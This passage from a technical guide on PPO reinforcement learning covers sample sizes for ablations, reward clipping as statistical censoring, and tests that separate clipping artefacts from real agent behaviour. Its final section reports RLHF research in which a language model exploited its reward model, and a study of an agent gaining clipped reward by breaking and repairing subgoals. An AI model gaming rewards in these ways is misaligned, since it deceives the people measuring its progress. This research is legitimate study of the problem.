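The number of runs depends on how large a difference is worth detecting and how much runs vary by chance. A common approximation for comparing two averages is

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

runs per version. This gives about an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The confidence intervals from Engstrom and colleagues make it possible to estimate the standard deviation between agents. With 80 agents per estimate, the formula gives:

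| | Gain from the extra steps | Standard deviation | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 557 | about 610 | 19 |
| Hopper | 371 | about 585 | 40 |
| Humanoid | 132 | about 92 | 8 |

These numbers apply to the whole bundle. Detecting the effect of a single step that provided half of the gain would take four times as many runs, or about 160 on Hopper. With five runs per version, a comparison on Walker2d would detect the full gain of 557 less than a third of the time.

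Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide a much broader measurement. They trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, with code adapted from CleanRL and 10 million steps per run. On DeepMind Control Suite tasks, where scores range from 0 to 1,000, the standard deviation between runs averaged 11.2 per cent of the range for returns over the whole of training. For the last 100,000 steps it averaged 13.3 per cent. The formula then gives:

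| Difference to detect | Runs per version, whole of training | Runs per version, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 5 | 7 |
| 100 points | 20 | 28 |
| 50 points | 80 | 113 |

With five runs per version, as in several of the studies above, a study can therefore detect only very large effects on a typical task. For such small samples, the effects must be slightly larger than the formula suggests. Using many tasks makes it easier to detect differences only in the average across tasks, since 56 games with five runs each provide 280 runs per implementation.

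An average can also be a poor summary. Tanaka and Mahmood tested whether the returns of PPO and another algorithm, SAC, followed a bell curve, and about two thirds of the results clearly did not. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed and the rest did much better.

If someone compares two identical versions on that task, with five runs each, there is about a 30 per cent chance that one will have at least two more failed runs than the other and look much worse. The median of three runs, which the 250,000-agent study used, would be a failed run about 22 per cent of the time.

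A step may also help by making failures rarer without improving the successful runs. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 30 to 15 per cent would take about 120 runs per version. Reporting every run's return, or plotting every learning curve as Tanaka and Mahmood recommend, at least shows the failures.

### Running an ablation

An ablation must change only one step. In Stable-Baselines3, removing `VecNormalize` to test reward scaling also removes observation normalisation, which may matter more. Setting `norm_reward` to False keeps the observations normalised but turns off both reward scaling and reward clipping. Setting `clip_reward` to a very large number removes only the clipping.

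CleanRL has a separate wrapper for each reward step, which allows four versions. With σ_t = 2, they treat raw rewards of 4 and 30 as follows:

| Version | 4 becomes | 30 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling and clipping | 2 | 10 |
| Scaling only | 2 | 15 |
| Clipping only | 4 | 10 |
| Neither | 4 | 30 |

Comparing the first two rows tests the limit, and comparing the second and fourth tests scaling. Deleting only `NormalizeReward` gives the third row, in which the limit of 10 applies to raw rewards and could hurt performance for reasons unrelated to scaling.

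Reward scaling and value clipping probably affect each other, so it makes sense to test them together, with both on, both off and each on alone. Comparing these four versions shows whether the benefit of scaling changes when value clipping is off. Measuring that change as precisely as the difference between two versions takes twice as many runs per version.

Each version needs its own learning rate. The four values between 0.00003 and 0.001 used in the 250,000-agent study are a reasonable start. Removing reward scaling mainly affects the critic, so the comparison would be fairer with separate rates for the policy and the critic than with CleanRL's shared rate.

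The final comparison should use new seeds, because the best result in a search is partly luck. If four learning rates are equally good, and each is run on five seeds with a standard deviation of 600 between runs, the best of the four averages will be about 275 points too high, which is half of the bundle's gain on Walker2d. The bias is worst when the learning rate is tuned for one version and left at its default for the other.

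A fair ablation scores each run by its raw, undiscounted return, recorded before any wrapper changes the reward. It also keeps library versions, time limits and the number of parallel environments the same across runs.

Suppose the standard deviation estimated from the search is 600, and a difference of 300 points would be worth having. The formula gives 16 × (600/300)² = 64 runs per version, or 128 to compare two versions. The search takes another 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 runs, for a total of 168. If that is too many, a smaller test can still reveal a large effect, but finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the step doesn't matter.

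## Telling a clipping spike from a change in behaviour

A histogram of the rewards in a rollout buffer may have a tall spike at 10 and nothing above it. The agent may have learned to reach some target and stop there, or it may be earning a wide range of rewards, with the code clipping all those above 10 to 10. A clipping spike can appear without any change in the agent.

### Censoring, truncation and real thresholds

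In statistical terms, reward clipping is censoring. It replaces each value past a limit with the limit, which preserves how many such values there were but not how large they were. Truncation drops those values altogether, though people sometimes use the word for clipping. (A truncated episode is unrelated. It is one that a time limit cuts short.) Plotting code can truncate data by accident because NumPy's histogram function ignores values outside the range that the user sets.

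Take five scaled rewards and a limit of 10:

| Treatment | Values in the record | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4, 7, 9, 12, 15 | 9.4 |
| Censoring | 4, 7, 9, 10, 10 | 8.0 |
| Truncation | 4, 7, 9 | 6.7 |

An agent that aims for a threshold usually produces a reward distribution with a different shape from a clipping spike. Suppose a robot's reward is the distance it throws a ball, and a throw of 10 metres or more unlocks another round. The robot learns to put extra effort into throws that would otherwise have landed at 9.5 metres. Few throws then land just short of 10 metres, many land just past it, and some go much further.

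| Cause | At the limit | Just below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censoring | Many identical values | No change | Nothing |
| Truncation | No spike | No change | Nothing |
| Agent aiming for a threshold | A pile, usually spread out | Often fewer values than expected | Often a tail |

Economists have studied the same pattern in people, such as taxpayers whose incomes cluster where the tax rate changes. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) points out that standard theory predicts a spike exactly at that point, but real incomes spread out around it. An agent with imperfect control over its results should produce a similar spread.

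### Five tests, cheapest first

The first check is to count the rewards that exactly equal the limit. Clipping sets every reward beyond the limit to the same number, whereas an agent's results usually scatter, say between 9.98 and 10.03. The log needs full precision, because rounding to one decimal place would turn both of those values into 10.0. A limit such as 0.3 has no exact binary form, so the comparison also has to use the same number type as the log.

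If the code scales rewards, exact repeats at 10 are strong evidence of clipping. σ_t normally changes at every step, so even a fixed reward of 30 for success produces slightly different scaled rewards. If σ_t is frozen or the code doesn't scale rewards, a task with a fixed top reward produces a spike at exactly one value without any clipping.

Normalisation alone can produce a hard edge with no exact repeats. Van Hasselt and colleagues normalised 10,000 values from a bell curve, using running statistics that gave the newest value half the weight. Every result fell between −1 and 1 without clipping.

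The next check is to plot the raw rewards from the same steps, which `get_original_reward` returns in Stable-Baselines3. A clipping spike should spread out into a tail. If the spike remains, it may come from the environment, an inner wrapper or the agent.

The third test is to count the rewards whose scaled value was at least 10 before clipping, as when measuring the clipped share, and compare that with the number of 10s logged over the same steps. The two counts should match. If the log has 1,600 tens and the raw rewards account for only 1,200, something else produced the other 400.

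The next test is to change the clipping limit. A quick version needs no training and consists of loading a saved policy, freezing σ_t, and running the same episodes with limits of 10 and 15. The policy doesn't receive the reward as input, so with identical random seeds and a deterministic simulator it acts identically in both runs. If clipping caused the spike at 10, it disappears when the limit is 15, and any rewards above 15 form a new spike there. If the agent's behaviour caused the spike, it stays near 10 in both runs.

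The last test is to train again without reward clipping, over several seeds, and compare the raw rewards with those from the clipped runs. If the distributions are similar, clipping probably changed the recorded rewards but not the final behaviour. If they clearly differ, clipping changed what the agent learned. This test takes the most compute, but the earlier ones can't show whether clipping affected learning.

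### A steady gain that looks like a plateau

Suppose that an agent's scaled final rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and that the limit is 10. Hold σ_t at 2, so the raw cut-off is 20. As the agent improves, the mean scaled reward rises from 8 to 10 and then to 12:

| True mean | Share at the limit | Recorded mean | Recorded standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16% | 7.83 | 1.73 |
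| 10 | 50% | 9.20 | 1.17 |
| 12 | 84% | 9.83 | 0.52 |

For a true mean μ and standard deviation s, the recorded mean is

10 − s ( aΦ(a) + φ(a) ), with a = (10 − μ)/s

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a.

The agent gains 2 each time, but the recorded mean rises by 1.37 and then by 0.63. The recorded standard deviation falls by 70 per cent, although the agent's results vary as much as before. Someone reading the log could easily conclude that the agent had stopped improving and begun to behave consistently.

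A small improvement raises the recorded mean only through the rewards still below the limit. At a true mean of 10, half of the rewards are below it, so a gain of 0.1 raises the recorded mean by 0.05. At a true mean of 12, the same gain raises it by 0.016. The median is more reliable than the mean because clipping doesn't affect it until half of the rewards reach the limit, after which it stays at 10.

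With 10,000 rewards and a true mean of 10, the tests would give these results:

- About 5,000 recorded rewards equal 10 exactly.
- The raw rewards form a smooth curve around 20, with no spike.
- About 5,000 raw rewards are above 20, on the same steps as the recorded 10s.
- With a limit of 12, about 1,600 rewards equal 12 and the spike at 10 is gone.

It may be possible to estimate the true mean without the raw rewards. In the last row of the table, 16 per cent of the rewards are below 10 and 2.3 per cent are below 8. If the rewards follow a bell curve, these values are one and two standard deviations below the mean, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 12. Censored regression applies the same idea to all the data. The estimate depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption, because the clipped log contains no information about how rewards above the limit are distributed.

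### Moving cut-offs and summed rewards

The count test fails if it uses one cut-off for a whole run in which σ_t drifts. Suppose the raw rewards have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4 throughout, but σ_t is 2 for the first 10,000 rewards and 2.5 for the next 10,000. The raw cut-off moves from 20 to 25:

| σ_t used for the count | Raw rewards past the cut-off |
|---|---|
| 2 for all | 10,000 |
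| 2.5 for all | 2,100 |
| Each reward's own σ_t | 6,100 |

Only the last count matches the number of recorded 10s. In a pooled histogram of raw rewards, the wrapper may have clipped a reward of 22 at one step and not at another, so clipping doesn't begin at a single value.

Converting the clipped rewards back to raw units can be even more misleading. If σ_t rises gradually from 2 to 2.5, multiplying each recorded 10 by its own σ_t spreads the spike between 20 and 25, which looks like the loose clustering of an agent that aims for a threshold. Looking for the spike in scaled units, or freezing σ_t while collecting the data, is safer.

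Episode returns need separate treatment. A recorder outside the clip adds up clipped rewards, so its totals may form several lumps instead of one spike. Suppose an episode offers three chances to score, the agent succeeds at each half of the time, and every success has a scaled value between 10 and 30. The clip reduces each success to 10. Before small energy costs, the logged returns are:

| Successes | Share of episodes | Logged return |
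|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 10 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 20 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 30 |

If the energy costs vary between 0 and 2, each lump spreads over the 2 points below its value in the table. Someone might mistake the four lumps for four strategies. The returns need not equal the limit exactly, so checking them for exact 10s would miss the clipping, and the tests should use single-step rewards instead.

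### When clipping changes what the agent does

Clipping can also cause a real change in behaviour, because reward beyond the limit no longer pays. Suppose an agent can hand in its work at any time, and each extra step of preparation raises the scaled final reward by 0.5. With γ = 0.99, waiting one more step is worthwhile if

0.99 (r + 0.5) > r

which holds until r reaches 49.5. With a limit of 10, the agent gains nothing by waiting once r reaches 10, and the delay costs it 1 per cent. It therefore learns to hand in the work at 10. If σ_t stays at 2, the raw rewards pile up around 20 instead of 99.

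Here the pile remains in the raw rewards, so that test alone would suggest a threshold in the task. Changing the clipping limit without retraining would leave the pile at 20, because the policy has already learned when to stop. After retraining with a limit of 15, the pile should move to about 30, whereas a pile caused by a threshold in the task would stay at 20.

A limit on high rewards also makes an agent more cautious. Suppose one action always has a scaled reward of 9, and another gives 4 or 16 with equal probability. The second averages 10, but only 7 after clipping at 10, so the agent learns to prefer the first. As it switches from the second action to the first, the average in a log of clipped rewards rises from 7 to 9, while the average before clipping falls from 10 to 9.

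According to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), clipping can still produce good results when the clipped reward is a good proxy for the real objective.

### Density tests and bunching estimates

Two methods that economists use to detect behaviour around a threshold can misidentify clipping as behaviour when applied to a reward log.

The first is a density test, which McCrary (2007) developed in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* to detect people adjusting a number to qualify for something. In one simulated example, 50,000 workers could join a training programme only if their earnings were at or below a limit. Some cut their hours to qualify, which left too few people just above the limit and too many just below. The direction is reversed for the throwing robot, which gains by being above its threshold.

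The test estimates the height of the distribution on each side of the cut-off, f₋ below and f₊ above, and then computes

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

A value far from zero suggests manipulation. The test assumes that the distribution would be smooth at the cut-off if nobody responded to it, and that people adjust their numbers in only one direction. If as many people move up as down, the effects can cancel. The test also needs ordinary, spread-out data on both sides of the cut-off.

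Clipped rewards have no data above the limit. If the spike counts as part of the lower side, the estimated density on the upper side, f₊, is zero and its logarithm is undefined. McCrary's formula puts values equal to the cut-off on the upper side, where a spike with share B of the data produces an estimated height of about 6B/h, where h is the bandwidth, the width of the region that the method averages over. With half of the rewards at the limit, the height is 3 for h = 1 and 6 for h = 0.5. This estimate keeps growing as h shrinks, whereas the estimate of a real density would approach a fixed value. The test would report a very strong discontinuity, although the agent had done nothing to create it.

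The test is more useful on raw rewards, with σ_t frozen and one reward per episode, because its standard-error formula assumes independent observations. With 10,000 episodes, h = 1 and a height of 0.2 on each side, the formula gives a standard error of 0.07 for θ, so the test could detect a difference in height of roughly 14 per cent.

The second method, bunching estimation, uses the size of a pile at a threshold to measure how strongly people respond to incentives. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, describes two kinds of threshold: kinks, where the reward for each additional unit changes, as when a higher tax rate begins, and notches, where the total reward changes abruptly, as when crossing the threshold triggers a fixed fee. The researcher estimates the distribution without the threshold, then calculates how far people must have moved to produce the pile.

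In the plateau example with a true mean of 8, the agent doesn't respond to the limit at all. The spike holds 15.9 per cent of the rewards, and the density at 10 is 0.121. An estimator that treats the density as flat near the limit would divide the share by the density and get 1.3, which would wrongly imply that the agent had lowered some of its rewards by up to 1.3 to land on 10.

Bunching estimates need strong assumptions even when people do respond. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) shows that the pile at a kink can't determine the strength of the response unless the researcher assumes something about the distribution that would exist without the kink. For self-employed married taxpayers in the United States, a common method gave an estimated response of 0.77, and a method with weaker assumptions gave 0.55.

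A reward limit is an extreme kink, equivalent to a 100 per cent tax on everything above it. In Bertanha and colleagues' model, everyone who would otherwise have gone past such a kink stops exactly on it, even if they respond only weakly to incentives. The number who stop there therefore doesn't show how strong the response is. A PPO user can remove the limit, train again and observe the distribution without it, which a tax economist usually can't do.

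### Published examples

An arXiv search found no published PPO reward log with a spike at the clip limit. The search did not cover GitHub issues or the wider web, where users would be more likely to post one. Two studies of language models are similar enough to be useful.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO. Without extra constraints, the reward-model scores gradually developed a long tail, because the model found patterns that scored well without giving answers that people or GPT-4 judged better. The researchers also standardised the scores and clipped them to various limits. Runs with larger limits looked similar at first but later reached higher rewards.

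If the log contained clipped scores, a larger limit could raise the logged rewards without changing behaviour. But the policies trained with larger limits also changed more, so the limit probably affected behaviour too. One of the limits was 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, clipping at this limit would produce a spike at each end, each containing 38 per cent of the scores. A log of clipped scores would also hide the long tail that was a sign of trouble.

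In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared clipped and unclipped rewards, as the tests above require. Their main experiments used a method without PPO's critic. A language model receives a reward at each step for the change in a progress score between 0 and 1, and the code clips that reward to ±0.3. Clipping affected 0.4 to 5.2 per cent of steps, depending on the task.

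This limit lets the agent gain reward by breaking a subgoal and then repairing it. If the agent breaks the first of three linked subgoals, the progress score falls by 0.83, but the agent loses only 0.3. Repairing it takes two steps that each add 0.3, so the agent gains 0.3 overall without making progress. Chen and colleagues looked for such cycles in 57,600 attempts at simulated household tasks. The cycles occurred in 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of attempts and did not become steadily more common, so the agent doesn't seem to have learned to exploit them. On average, clipping removed slightly more reward than it added.

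They also retrained on a shopping task with the limit raised from 0.3 to 1, which clips nothing. This increased the success rate from 63.0 to 67.7 per cent. A second run with the limit at 0.3 reached 63.2 per cent, so the gain is much larger than the difference between the two runs at 0.3, but there was only one comparable run without clipping.
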